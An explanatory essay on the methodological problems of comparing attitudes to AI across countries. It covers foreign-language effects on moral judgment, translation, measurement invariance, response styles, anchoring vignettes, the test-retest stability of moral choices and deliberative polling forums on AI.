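Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined 46 samples with a total of 9,672 people. They measured the effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, for which 0.2 is conventionally small. The average effect was 0.23, but it varied with the type of problem:

| Type of problem | Average effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
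|---|---|---|
| Personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.41 |
| Impersonal dilemmas, such as the switch | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Everyday moral judgements | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.28 |

On the same scale, Costa and colleagues found footbridge effects of 0.30 in their first experiment and 0.59 in their second. The average for personal dilemmas is close to the first and about half the second. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, cites a meta-analysis with lower estimates, in which even the effect for personal dilemmas fell below the usual threshold for "small".

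Researchers disagree about who is most affected by using a foreign language. Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021), in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, analysed 47 experiments and found that the effect depended on how similar the two languages were but not on proficiency. Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, found a weaker effect among people who rated their reading ability higher. *Bilinguals on the footbridge*, a review of 57 studies, reports a consistent effect on personal dilemmas at intermediate proficiency and an inconsistent one at high proficiency.

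Recent experiments have not settled whether using a foreign language changes people's moral decisions. Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete (2026), in *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*, found no effect in two preregistered studies. In the first study, though, people using a foreign language took longer, felt less confident and changed their decisions more often when they could reconsider.

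Dylman and Samuel (2026), in *Does linguistic similarity matter in the foreign language effect in decision making*, found no significant effect among 104 English speakers in Britain but did find one in a second experiment in Swedish. They compared native speakers with people who had learned the language later, rather than randomly assigning bilinguals to a language, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

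The original explanation was that a foreign language dampens emotion, which makes pushing a man to his death feel less terrible. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) tested this in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*. They found that a foreign language reduced emotion in both the footbridge and the switch dilemmas but changed decisions only in the footbridge dilemma, and that the reduction in emotion did not statistically explain this change. They suggest that a foreign language instead makes social and moral norms harder to recall, since people learn most of them in their native language.

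A third explanation is that the extra effort of using a foreign language makes people think more carefully. Costa and colleagues found some support for this. In their study, 60% of students tested in a foreign language solved at least one of three logic puzzles, compared with 47% in their native language. However, Hu and colleagues cite other studies that found no difference on such puzzles. They also describe an Italian study that does not fit the emotion account. Its participants had spoken both Italian and Venetian, a regional language, since infancy and found them equally emotional, but still made different moral decisions in each.

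None of these experiments asked about AI. Most survey questions about AI are probably closer to everyday moral judgements than to the footbridge dilemma, so I expect a small effect.

In two of the largest samples in Zhu and colleagues' data, 708 and 667 people judged everyday acts, and the effects were just 0.04 and 0.01. Diverting a self-driving car also resembles the switch dilemma more than the footbridge dilemma. The effect could be larger for emotional questions, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who wants to die.

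A direct test would be fairly simple. A pollster could randomly assign bilingual Indians to Hindi or English and ask whether AI worries them. If about half the people in each group said yes, about 770 people per language would give a margin of error of 5 points on the difference.

### Do countries look more alike in English?

The largest human study of questionnaire language across countries, *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?* (Harzing, 2005), surveyed 3,419 students in 24 countries. Half the students in each country received the questionnaire in English and half in their native language. It covered cultural values, the ideal job and reasons for choosing university courses, but again not AI. According to a summary of the project, *Language effects in international mail surveys* (2018), differences between countries were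 larger in the native-language version on 64 of the 68 questions.

One interpretation is that answering in English hides real differences, either because it brings English-speaking norms to mind or because people use the answer scale more cautiously. In another study, Harzing found that people chose the middle of the scale more often on English questionnaires and gave more extreme answers on native-language ones. Suppose two countries average 4.4 and 2.6 on a five-point scale in their own languages. If English moves both averages a fifth of the way towards the midpoint of 3, they become 4.12 and 2.68, and the gap shrinks from 1.8 to 1.44 although nobody's opinion has changed.

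But the native-language gaps could also be too large. Each translation adds its own errors, which can make countries' answers differ more, whereas everyone who answers in English reads the same words. The smaller gaps in English therefore do not show which version is closer to the truth.

Comparing countries that share a language can help test whether translation errors explain why gaps between countries shrink when respondents answer in English. Austria and Germany both took part in Harzing's study. If their students read the same German text, a translation error would affect both countries' answers and largely cancel out in the comparison. If the gaps between such countries also shrank when students answered in English, translation errors would be an unlikely explanation.

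### The price of using only English

OpenAI's survey and PRISM avoided translation by recruiting people who could read English. This guarantees that all respondents see the same words, but in many countries it excludes most of the population. Suppose 10% of adults in a country read English well, and 70% of them want chatbots to discuss politics freely, compared with 50% of everyone else. The national figure is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 50% = 52%, but an English-only survey would report 70%, an 18-point error that few translation errors would match.

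In an English-only survey, most Americans answer in their native language, while most Brazilians and Japanese answer in a foreign one. Any effect of using a foreign language will therefore look like a national difference. The problem is probably smaller where people use English every day at school or work, as many educated Nigerians do.

*Key Issues in International Survey Research* argues against using a single language, because the language of a questionnaire affects people's answers. A sensible compromise is to offer translations but randomly give some bilingual respondents the English version. The pollster could then estimate how much language affects answers in each country and still reach people who know no English.

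### Giving a language model the same questions

Researchers can also give one language model the same questionnaire in several languages. Because the model stays the same, a shift in its answers larger than its usual variation must come from the question or its language, not from a different group of people.

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular test of political views, in English, Spanish and French. All the models remained on the economic left, but between four and five of the ten pairs of models swapped places when the language changed from English, about as many as a random reshuffle would produce. Some models had nearly identical scores, however, so small shifts were enough to reorder them.

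The researchers then replaced the official Spanish and French versions with new machine translations. The wording changed in 55 of the 62 Spanish statements, but 12 of the 13 clearest shifts between languages remained. A separate check found ten statements whose meaning had changed in the official Spanish version. These ten accounted for 17% of the total Spanish–English movement on the economic scale and 22% on the social scale, not much more than their 16% share of the questionnaire. Obvious mistranslations were therefore not the main cause of the shifts.

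Wording still affected the answers. GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, scored 2.1 points further right on economics in the official Spanish version than in English, but the difference disappeared when the researchers paraphrased both versions. Results also vary between studies. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite another team that found almost no differences when it gave models 239 political statements in five Western European languages.

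In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) tested whether language changes the gap between nations in a model's answers. They gave 24 questions about values to JEV, a model that returns a probability for each answer option instead of writing text, and told it to answer as various Saudis and Americans. They compared the gap between its Saudi and American answers with published differences between the two countries. Measured in the direction of the published differences, JEV's gap was 87% of their size in English and 62% in Arabic. For example, in English its imagined Saudis agreed more strongly than its imagined Americans that nobody should ever break an organisation's rules, but in Arabic the two groups answered alike.

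JEV gave almost the same answers each time, so random variation cannot explain the smaller gap. Asseri and Asseri combined English instructions with Arabic questions and vice versa, and traced the smaller gap mainly to the language of the questions. The translation could be the cause, but so could JEV's training, which was mostly in English. Its developer acknowledges that it is less accurate in other languages.

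These experiments do not measure how human readers respond. A model's answers in Arabic depend on the Arabic text in its training data, and the Saudis it simulates may be stereotypes. Models could still help pollsters before a survey begins by identifying questions whose answers shift between languages, so that human translators can examine them. But they would miss some problems. For example, a model may correctly infer from context that *KI-Sicherheit* means preventing harm, while a German respondent thinks of stolen passwords.

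## Does the same score mean the same thing in every country?

Even with a flawless translation, people with the same opinion of AI may choose different numbers, because some give a 5 out of 5 only to things they feel passionately about and others give it to anything they like. Researchers look for such differences by testing for measurement invariance, which means that a set of questions relates to the underlying attitude in the same way in every country.

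### How an attitude becomes a number

Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so researchers ask several questions about it and infer it from the answers. In the standard model, which Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) explain in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, each answer is a sum:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The intercept is the average answer of people whose attitude is zero. Researchers can set zero anywhere, such as at the average attitude in one of the countries. The loading is how many points the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The error is everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread word.

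Suppose people in two countries rate the statement "AI will improve my life" from 1 to 5. Their average attitude is zero in both countries and the loading is 0.8, but the intercept is 3.0 in country A and 3.5 in country B. The average answers are

country A: 3.0 + 0.8 × 0 = 3.0

country B: 3.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3.5

Country B looks half a point more favourable than country A, although people in both have the same attitude. The translation in B may be easier to agree with, or people there may agree more readily in general. Even if A's true attitude were half a unit higher, its average answer would be only 3.4, still below B's.

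Unequal loadings cause a different error. If the loading is 0.8 in country A and 0.4 in country B, the same difference in attitude moves the answers half as far in B. Suppose young people's attitudes are half a unit higher than old people's in both countries. Young people would then score 0.4 points higher in A but only 0.2 points higher in B, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that age matters less in B.

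Methodologists distinguish three main levels of invariance, and each level in the table includes the conditions above it.

| Level | Condition | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same questions measure one attitude in every country | No numbers yet |
| Metric | Loadings are also equal | How attitudes relate to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Intercepts are also equal | Average attitudes |

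To find out which level a questionnaire reaches, researchers first fit the model separately in each country, then require equal loadings across countries, and finally require equal intercepts as well. Each added requirement usually worsens the model's fit to the data. Researchers often measure fit with the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit, and commonly reject a level if its requirement lowers the CFI by more than about 0.01. According to a review that Leitgöb and colleagues cite, very few comparative studies in the social sciences run these tests.

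Because invariance tests compare questions with one another, pollsters cannot run them on a single question such as Pew's, and the tests miss a distortion that affects every question equally. If a scale has four questions with equal loadings and people in country B add half a point to one of them, that question stands out and scalar invariance fails. If they add half a point to all four, their answers look exactly like those of people who are more favourable to AI, and the scale passes.

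### Habits of agreeing and exaggerating

Response styles can easily cause this kind of distortion. Some people agree with almost any statement, some choose the ends of the scale, and others stay near the middle.

The usual remedy for ready agreement is to include reversed items, which express the opposite view. Imagine a country where the true average on "AI will improve my life" is 3.4 out of 5, but people rate their agreement half a point too high on every statement, so the survey records 3.9. For "AI will make my life worse", it records 3.1 instead of 2.6. The researcher reverses the second score (6 − 3.1 = 2.9) and averages it with the first, which gives the correct figure of 3.4.

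Reversed items do not correct for extreme answers. If someone turns every 4 into a 5 and every 2 into a 1, the average will still be too high. Reversed items also make a questionnaire longer, and a hurried respondent can easily overlook a "not".

Positive and negative attitudes towards AI may be separate rather than opposite ends of one scale. *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* tests a questionnaire that contains both positive and negative statements. A model that assumed a single attitude behind all the answers fitted very badly, with a CFI of 0.63. A model with separate positive and negative attitudes reached 0.85, or 0.93 after adjustments. Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025), in *GAAIS-J*, also found two attitudes among 3,689 Japanese people, but only after dropping one statement and allowing for extra links between some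 of the others.

These results fit the idea that many people feel both hope and fear. But a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content could also contribute, because it raises scores on both kinds of statement and makes them seem less opposed than they are.

Surveys that ask about excitement and nervousness in separate statements, as Ipsos does, have the same problem when they compare countries. People in a country that scores high on both may be ambivalent, or they may agree readily. If *E* and *N* are the true percentages and *a* is the number of points that ready agreement adds to each, then

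reported excitement = *E* + *a*

reported nervousness = *N* + *a*

If a tendency to agree with survey statements raises agreement with two statements equally, it doesn't affect a ranking of countries by the difference between the two percentages. For example, 75% of people in country A might say they are excited about AI and 60% that they are nervous, compared with 55% and 40% in country B. The difference is 15 points in both countries. But the difference doesn't explain why both percentages are higher in A. People there might have stronger feelings of both kinds, or they might feel the same as people in B but be 20 points more likely to agree with any statement.

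A pollster could tell these explanations apart by adding a statement that AI products make the respondent feel calm. Ambivalent people would say they were excited and nervous but would hesitate to say they were nervous and calm. People who agree with everything would agree with all three statements.

Changes over time can help too. Nervousness in India rose 14 points between 2024 and 2025, while excitement rose only 2 points. A fixed habit of agreeing can't explain the rise in nervousness, because it would have left both figures unchanged.

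### Judging yourself by the people around you

A man who is 5 feet 9 inches will probably feel tall in a country where men average 5 feet 8, while a man who is 5 feet 11 will probably feel short where they average 6 feet. If both rate their height from "short" to "tall", the shorter man will give the higher rating. Heine, Lehman and colleagues use this example in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (2002) to explain the reference-group effect, in which people rate themselves against their compatriots. This effect hides real differences between countries, and it hides more as those differences grow.

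The researchers suspected that this effect explained a puzzle about individualism. Scholars in many fields describe East Asians as more collectivist than North Americans, but questionnaires do not reliably show this difference. The team found 76 published comparisons, of which only 42 went in the expected direction, not significantly more than half. Yet when the team showed a standard questionnaire to 14 academics who specialised in Japan, the academics' answers on balance fitted the expected pattern on all 23 statements.

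The team then gave the questionnaire to 27 Canadians who had taught in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. With the ordinary wording, the expected difference between the groups was weak. When the team asked participants to compare themselves with people of the other nationality, the difference became strong. When it asked them to compare themselves with their compatriots, the overall pattern reversed.

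Some psychologists think the view of the Japanese as collectivist is an outdated stereotype, which both the academics and the participants might have been repeating. Heine and colleagues therefore also analysed questionnaires that mentioned no comparison group, completed by about 1,700 other people, mostly students. Canadians of European descent were more independent than those of Asian descent, and Japanese students who had spent time in the West were more independent than those who had not. But the comparison of Canada with Japan did not show the expected pattern, although the two countries should differ more than groups within either country. It is hard to see how stereotypes could produce this result.

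*What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* disputes the effect with international data on social status. People in richer countries rated their status higher, whereas rich and poor countries should have similar averages if people compared themselves only with their compatriots. This is good evidence that local comparisons don't erase every national difference, but they could still shrink some. Heine and colleagues never argued that comparison is the only thing that affects answers. Status may also be a special case, since films and news show people how foreigners live, but few people know how confident foreigners feel about using a chatbot.

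In AI surveys, the effect is probably strongest when people rate themselves. Someone rating the statement "I am good at using AI" will naturally compare themselves with colleagues and friends, which they don't need to do when rating "AI will improve my life."

### Measuring people's standards

Researchers can also measure the standards that people apply. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004), respondents rate themselves and then use the same scale to rate several imaginary people, described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. For a question about how much say people have in government, one vignette describes Moses, who lacks clean drinking water, cannot vote and "suffers in silence". Respondents all read about the same situation, so differences in how they rate Moses reveal differences in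 their standards.

A simplified version of the correction uses two vignettes:

corrected answer = (own rating − lower vignette) / (higher vignette − lower vignette)

This correction could be applied to worry about AI. Dana rates her own worry at 4, a mildly worried character at 2 and a very worried character at 5. Her corrected answer is (4 − 2)/(5 − 2), or 0.67. Emil rates himself at 3 and the same characters at 1 and 3, so his corrected answer is (3 − 1)/(3 − 1), or 1. Dana's raw rating is higher, but Emil's corrected answer is higher because he considers himself as worried as the very worried character, while Dana considers herself less worried than that character.

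King and colleagues tested their vignettes on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico in 2002. On the ordinary question, Mexicans reported less say in government than the Chinese did, even though Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party. Correcting the answers with the vignettes reversed the order, because 40% of the Chinese respondents thought they had less say than Moses, a character in one of the vignettes.

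The method usually needs five to seven vignettes per question, which takes up interview time, though a pollster can save money by giving them to only some respondents. It also assumes response consistency, meaning that people judge themselves and the characters by the same standards, and vignette equivalence, meaning that everyone understands a character's situation in the same way.

*Promises and pitfalls of anchoring vignettes in health survey research* tests both assumptions, mainly with data from 52,388 people in ten countries. The results were encouraging for response consistency, but people from different countries and social groups seemed to think that the same vignette described different levels of health. Vignettes about AI could easily fail in the same way, because people who read about a nurse whose hospital uses AI to check X-rays will imagine very different hospitals.

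Forced choices are a cheaper way to deal with response styles. People who have to choose between "AI excites me" and "AI worries me" cannot agree with both, and they have no extreme or middle answers to favour. But their answers show only which feeling is stronger. Someone who cares intensely about both privacy and fairness can make the same choices as someone who cares about neither.

Forced choices do not remove the reference-group effect. In the experiments in *How are personality judgments made*, people's ratings depended on their comparison group both when they used a seven-point scale and when they chose between two answers.

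People in richer countries look more worried about AI both when Ipsos asks whether they agree with separate statements and when Pew asks them to choose among three answers. A tendency to agree with statements therefore can't be the only reason that people in poorer countries look more hopeful.

### How AI questionnaires performed

The AIAS-4 measures general attitudes to AI by asking people to rate four statements from 1 to 10. Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) tested it on 511 people in Poland, 230 in the United Kingdom and 300 in the United States. It reached configural invariance but only partial metric invariance, because the researchers had to let the loading of the statement about humanity differ between countries. Scalar invariance failed because requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI by 0.025, which is over the limit of 0.01. The researchers advise against comparing general attitudes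 across the three countries.

They suggest that people may have different attitudes to what AI does for them and what it does for humanity. The translation could also have contributed. The English statement says that AI is "positive for humanity", while the Polish version adds, after a slash, that it brings humanity benefits.

The average answers give a clue to why the intercepts differed:

| Statement | Poland | United Kingdom | United States |
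|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve my life | 5.35 | 5.06 | 5.80 |
| AI will improve my work | 4.98 | 5.09 | 5.53 |
| I will use AI in the future | 5.83 | 6.19 | 7.14 |
| AI is positive for humanity | 5.66 | 5.57 | 6.17 |

Americans scored about half a point higher than Poles on three of the statements but 1.3 points higher on the one about future use. Perhaps more Americans expect their employers to require AI, which wouldn't mean they like it any better. The American lead averages 0.7 points across all four statements and 0.5 without the one about future use.

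Americans scored highest on every statement, so the American sample was probably the most favourable to AI. The order of Poles and Britons changed from one statement to the next, so the scale can't show which of the two groups likes AI more. The Polish sample was also seven to eight years older on average than the other two, and an invariance test does not correct for that difference.

Scores were more comparable across countries on a questionnaire about a different subject, people's confidence that they could learn to use AI. *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide* (Oksanen, Osma and colleagues, 2026) covered the United States, Brazil, Japan, South Africa, Australia and seven European countries. The comparison between countries used 13,796 responses, while the study's total of 20,173 includes additional Finnish surveys. The scale narrowly reached scalar invariance. Requiring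 equal intercepts lowered the CFI by 0.009, just within the usual limit of 0.01.

Scores could range from 5 to 35, and national averages ran from 19.3 in Japan to 28.7 in Brazil. It would be risky to conclude that Brazilians are that much more confident, because all five statements begin "I'm confident in my ability to" and none is worded in the opposite direction. If the Japanese phrase for this sounded boastful, or if Japanese people tended to answer modestly, Japan's averages on all five statements would fall together, and the scale could still pass a test of comparability across countries.

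Translation can't explain every gap. South Africans averaged 28.1 and Australians 21.8, though both answered in English. But Oksanen and colleagues acknowledge that their South African and Brazilian samples overrepresented educated people with good access to technology. Such people may also feel especially capable when they compare themselves with their compatriots.

Many tests of AI questionnaires compare groups within one country. *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compares men with women, and students of different subjects with each other, among 920 Chinese undergraduates. *Adaptation and Psychometric Properties of an Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence Scale (AIAS-4)* compares male and female nurses in Peru. Even if a questionnaire works equally well for Chinese men and women, its scores may not be comparable between China and Peru.

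Research on other subjects suggests that questions about feelings are harder to compare than questions about events. *Life satisfaction around the world*, which covers 65 nations, tested different language versions of a life satisfaction scale within six countries. None of the six reached scalar invariance, although Canada, China and India came close.

By contrast, *The Water Insecurity Experiences (WISE) Scales are suitable for use* reports scalar invariance across the United States, Australia, Bangladesh, Brazil and Uganda for questions about problems with water. People may likewise find it easier to report consistently whether a chatbot has given them a wrong answer than how much they trust chatbots.

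### Does a failed test matter?

If researchers compared countries only when a measure passed these tests, they would have to give up many comparisons. The political scientist Christian Welzel thinks that would be a mistake. In *Non-invariance?* (2023), Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues call the failure of these tests an overstated problem.

One of their arguments is arithmetical. Answer scales have ends, and answers bunch together when a country's average is close to one of them. This limits how strongly two questions can correlate. If 50% of people in country A agree with each of two statements, and they are the same people, the correlation is 1. In country B, 90% agree with one statement and 60% with the other. Even if everyone who accepts the less popular statement also accepts the popular one, the correlation is only

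(0.60 − 0.90 × 0.60) / √(0.90 × 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.40) = 0.41

The statements look less closely related in B, although people there may understand them exactly as people in A do.

Welzel also thinks that a measure deserves trust if it correlates with other variables as theory predicts. In a 2016 response that the methodologist Maksim Rudnev published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complained that scholars reject measures despite their "meaningful, important and powerful" links with them. Rudnev had defended invariance tests in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*. When Rudnev tried to test Welzel and Inglehart's measure of self-expression values, it varied so much between countries that his models did not converge on an answer.

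Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied to Welzel's team in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022). The two teams disagree partly about what a value score is. In the equation, one underlying attitude produces all the answers, so the answers should be related. Welzel's team instead treats a value score as an index built from separate components, much as a cost-of-living index combines rent and food. Rent and food prices need not rise together for the index to be useful. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel's team gave too little reason for treating values this way and ignored how hard it is to validate such an index. They also think statistical methods designed for ordered answer categories can deal with bunching.

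Their most important objection is that checking a measure against other national characteristics assumes that its scores are comparable. Suppose people in poorer countries agree more readily with any statement. A score for AI optimism based on agreement would then be higher in poorer countries even if attitudes were the same everywhere. A researcher who expected poorer countries to be more optimistic about AI would mistake this pattern for evidence that the score was valid.

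*Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* accepts that invariance tests can mislead when the data violate the tests' assumptions. But it presents evidence, partly from simulations and the World Values Survey, that bias can also affect the correlations Welzel's team relies on. In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel's team answered its critics by repeating that differences in national averages on scales with fixed ends are enough to make the tests fail.

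Welzel's team is right that a failed test does not prove that people understood the questions differently. But that doesn't make the scores comparable, and Meuleman and colleagues' objection is hard to answer for anyone who wants to rank countries. Bunching probably doesn't explain why the AIAS-4 failed, because the national averages all lay between about 5 and 7 on a ten-point scale. It is a more serious possibility for Oksanen and colleagues' scale, on which Brazilians averaged 5.7 out of 7 per statement.

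### Comparing countries without exact equality

Loadings and intercepts are less likely to be exactly equal across countries as researchers add more countries, so statisticians have developed methods that tolerate some differences. Leitgöb and colleagues, several of whom also signed the reply to Welzel, describe two. Bayesian approximate invariance allows every loading and intercept to differ slightly between countries but treats large differences as unlikely. Alignment assumes that most are nearly equal but allows a few large differences.

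The AIAS-4 averages illustrate how alignment works. Americans led Poles by 0.45, 0.55, 1.31 and 0.51 points on the four statements. This example assumes equal loadings for simplicity. A computer tries many values for the true lead, measures how far each observed lead is from it, and adds up the square roots of those distances. Because of the square roots, several small mismatches add more to the total than a single large one of the same combined size. The total is about 2.12 for a lead of 0.71, the ordinary average, but only 1.34 for a lead of 0.51. Alignment would therefore put the true lead at about half a point and treat the 1.31-point lead on future use as the exception.

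This estimate is reasonable if the other three statements are sound. If a translation error had affected those three but not the statement about future use, alignment would wrongly identify the statement about future use as the faulty one. Alignment also cannot detect an answering habit that shifts all four answers equally.

Researchers can also look for groups of countries in which a questionnaire passes the ordinary tests. They might find that scores are comparable among the Nordic countries and among Latin American countries but not between the two regions. An AI company could then safely compare Sweden with Denmark, but it would need reversed items, vignettes or some other evidence before concluding that Brazilians are more enthusiastic than Swedes.

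## Would the same people and the same countries answer the same way again?

In cross-country surveys, each person usually answers only once, so the results can't show whether the same person would have answered differently a week later. Psychologists have tested this by asking the same people the same moral questions several times.

### How often people contradict themselves

Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, describes a project with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in which people judged the same six dilemmas three times, 6 to 8 days apart. In one dilemma, a man on a pier can draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards one by making loud noises. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether he should do it.

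In the first two sessions, 288 people, nearly all of them British, gave usable answers. Their ratings in the two sessions had an average correlation of 0.66. For a typical dilemma, about half changed their rating, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale, from favouring an act to opposing it or the reverse.

Few of these changes seem to have been welcome ones, in which people thought again and found a better reason. Only about a fifth of the switches came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing a dilemma. A considered change of mind should also last, but people who switched sides between the first two sessions were more likely than others to switch again in the third. Rehren found that agreement with general moral statements was about equally unstable, so the dilemmas were not unusually hard to answer consistently.

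Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, studied choices between two options, which AI developers often use to learn people's moral views. Participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that participants would not recognise the repeated pairs.

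The analysis of the larger experiment covered 52 people. Participants repeated their usual choice more than 99% of the time on average when nearly everyone preferred the same patient, but 86% to 88% of the time when opinion was divided. Five of the 52 were perfectly consistent.

People were least consistent when their other choices implied that the two patients deserved nearly equal priority. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice, so haste is unlikely to be the main cause of the inconsistency.

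Boerstler and colleagues also trained a statistical model on each person's choices in each session. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73% for models of two different people. This gap may understate how much more people resemble themselves than strangers. The models were imperfect, and even those of an imaginary participant who followed fixed rules agreed on only 89% of pairs. The models used to compare different people also drew on all of each person's sessions, which should have made them less noisy than models of a single session.

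### Random error or a change of view?

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of the same kind, analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Between 6% and 20% of answers differed from the person's own usual choice, depending on the pair of patients.

To find out whether people had changed their views or were just answering inconsistently, the researchers compared two measures. One was how consistently a person answered the six repeated pairs. The other was how much the person's way of deciding seemed to change. For each session, they fitted a model that predicted the person's choices from eight features of the patients, such as years on the waiting list. They then had the models from different sessions choose between patients in 10,000 new pairs and calculated

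model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.70.

The researchers split participants at the median on each measure:

| | Models more stable | Models less stable |
|---|---|---|
| Answers more stable | 147 people | 49 people |
| Answers less stable | 55 people | 153 people |

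The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models kept weighing the patients' features in much the same way but changed their answers on particular pairs, which looks like random error. The 49 with stable answers but unstable models came to rely on fewer features. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or grown tired of reading eight features per patient.

The 153 people who were unstable on both measures are the hardest to interpret. They may have changed their priorities between sessions, or they may have answered partly at random, which would also produce a different model each time because 60 choices is little data to learn from. Keswani and colleagues accept that choices alone cannot show why a person changed, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

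A person's models agreed less the further apart the two sessions were. This is some evidence of real change, because random errors would be just as common after two days as after eight. The relationship was weak, though, with a correlation of −0.12.

These estimates may not match the error in an ordinary poll. Of the 1,410 participants, 1,006 dropped out, failed an attention check or completed too few sessions, and those who remained were probably more careful than most respondents. But making 60 decisions about dying patients is more tiring than answering one question about chatbots, and fatigue may have made their answers less consistent.

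None of the studies compares countries. Rehren studied mainly British participants, and Boerstler and colleagues studied mainly Americans. Keswani and colleagues report their participants' age, race and gender but not their nationality. It is still unknown whether people in India or Japan contradict themselves more often than people in Britain, and the answer affects any comparison between these countries.

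### What inconsistent answers do to national figures

Suppose that everyone has a settled opinion but gives the opposite answer with probability *e*, perhaps because of a passing mood. If the true share of people who say yes is *p*, then

reported share = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *p*(1 − 2*e*) + *e*

chance that a person's two answers differ = 2*e*(1 − *e*)

Keswani and colleagues counted how often people departed from their usual choice, so their 6% to 20% corresponds to an *e* of roughly 0.06 to 0.20. At those rates, two answers from the same person would differ 11% to 32% of the time. In the project that Rehren describes, 14% of people switched sides between two sessions, which implies an *e* of about 0.08.

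| True share | Reported if *e* = 0.06 | Reported if *e* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 59% | 56% |
| 80% | 76% | 68% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% |

Errors pull every figure towards 50%, so they usually make differences between countries look smaller. If *e* is 0.20 in both countries, a true gap of 20 points, between 60% and 80%, is measured as 12 points.

If the error rate *e* differs between countries, errors can also create a gap. Suppose 80% of people in both countries want a human to check an AI system's medical advice. With an *e* of 0.06 in the first country and 0.20 in the second, a pollster would report 76% and 68%. Errors can also reverse the order. If only 75% of people in the first country wanted the check, the pollster would report 72% there, which is still higher than the 68% reported in the second.

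Differences of this kind are plausible because people make more errors on questions they find hard. A question about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, may be easy in a country where many people use them and hard in one where few people have heard of them.

Interviewing more people would not help, but interviewing some of them twice would. If a share *d* of people change their answer, then

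*e* = (1 − √(1 − 2*d*)) / 2

true share = (reported share − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

If 32% change their answer, *e* is 0.20, and a reported 68% becomes (0.68 − 0.20)/0.60, or 80%. With 300 repeat interviews, the margin of error on the 32% is about 5 points, so the corrected figure could be from about 76% to 86%, even before allowing for error in the 68%.

The formula also assumes that people have a settled opinion, which Zaller and Feldman doubt. If everyone in a country had mixed feelings about strict rules for AI and said yes to them four times out of five, the reported share would be 80%, and 32% of people would change their answer between interviews. The formula would turn the 80% into 100%, which is correct in the sense that everyone leans towards strict rules, but hides how mixed their feelings are.

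### Whether information and discussion move people's views

People may also change their answers because they have learned something. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab studies this with Deliberative Polling, in which ordinary people answer a survey, read balanced information, discuss it in small groups, ask experts questions and then answer the survey again.

The lab has organised several forums on AI with technology companies. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a page from the centre that houses the lab, describes one on AI chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes another, held in November 2025 with 503 people in India and the United States. Meta's partners for this forum included Microsoft, Cohere and PayPal.

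A third forum covered Turkey, Saudi Arabia, India, Nigeria and South Africa. According to Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants had a positive view of AI agents but wanted to control their interactions with them. They were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks on their own without showing what they were doing. They also used AI tools more after the forum. This change was real, but taking part made the participants less typical of their countries.

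People's views can also change. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* analyses a national deliberation. At the start, participants were most excited about using AI to find information and least excited about using it for social interaction. Support on at least one question rose notably after the discussions.

Before-and-after comparisons can mislead when people drop out between surveys. Serban reports that 1,068 Indians answered the baseline survey. Of the 570 people in the treatment and control groups, 271 completed the survey that followed the deliberation. If 50% of the 570 had supported a policy at first, including 60% of the 271, comparing the overall results of the two surveys would show a 10-point rise even if nobody had changed their mind. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the first and second answers of the same 271 people.

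They also need a control group, since opinions may shift because of the news or because people have seen the questions before. In the four-country forum, another 1,108 people completed both surveys without deliberating. The estimate is then

effect of deliberation = change among participants − change in the control group

If support for a rule rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 54% in the control group, deliberation added 8 points.

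Even those 8 points would not prove that anyone's view had changed, because discussion can also make people's answers more consistent. If 80% supported the rule all along and *e* fell from 0.20 to 0.06 as people came to understand the question, reported support would rise from 68% to 76%. Researchers could check this by asking each question twice before the forum and twice after it.

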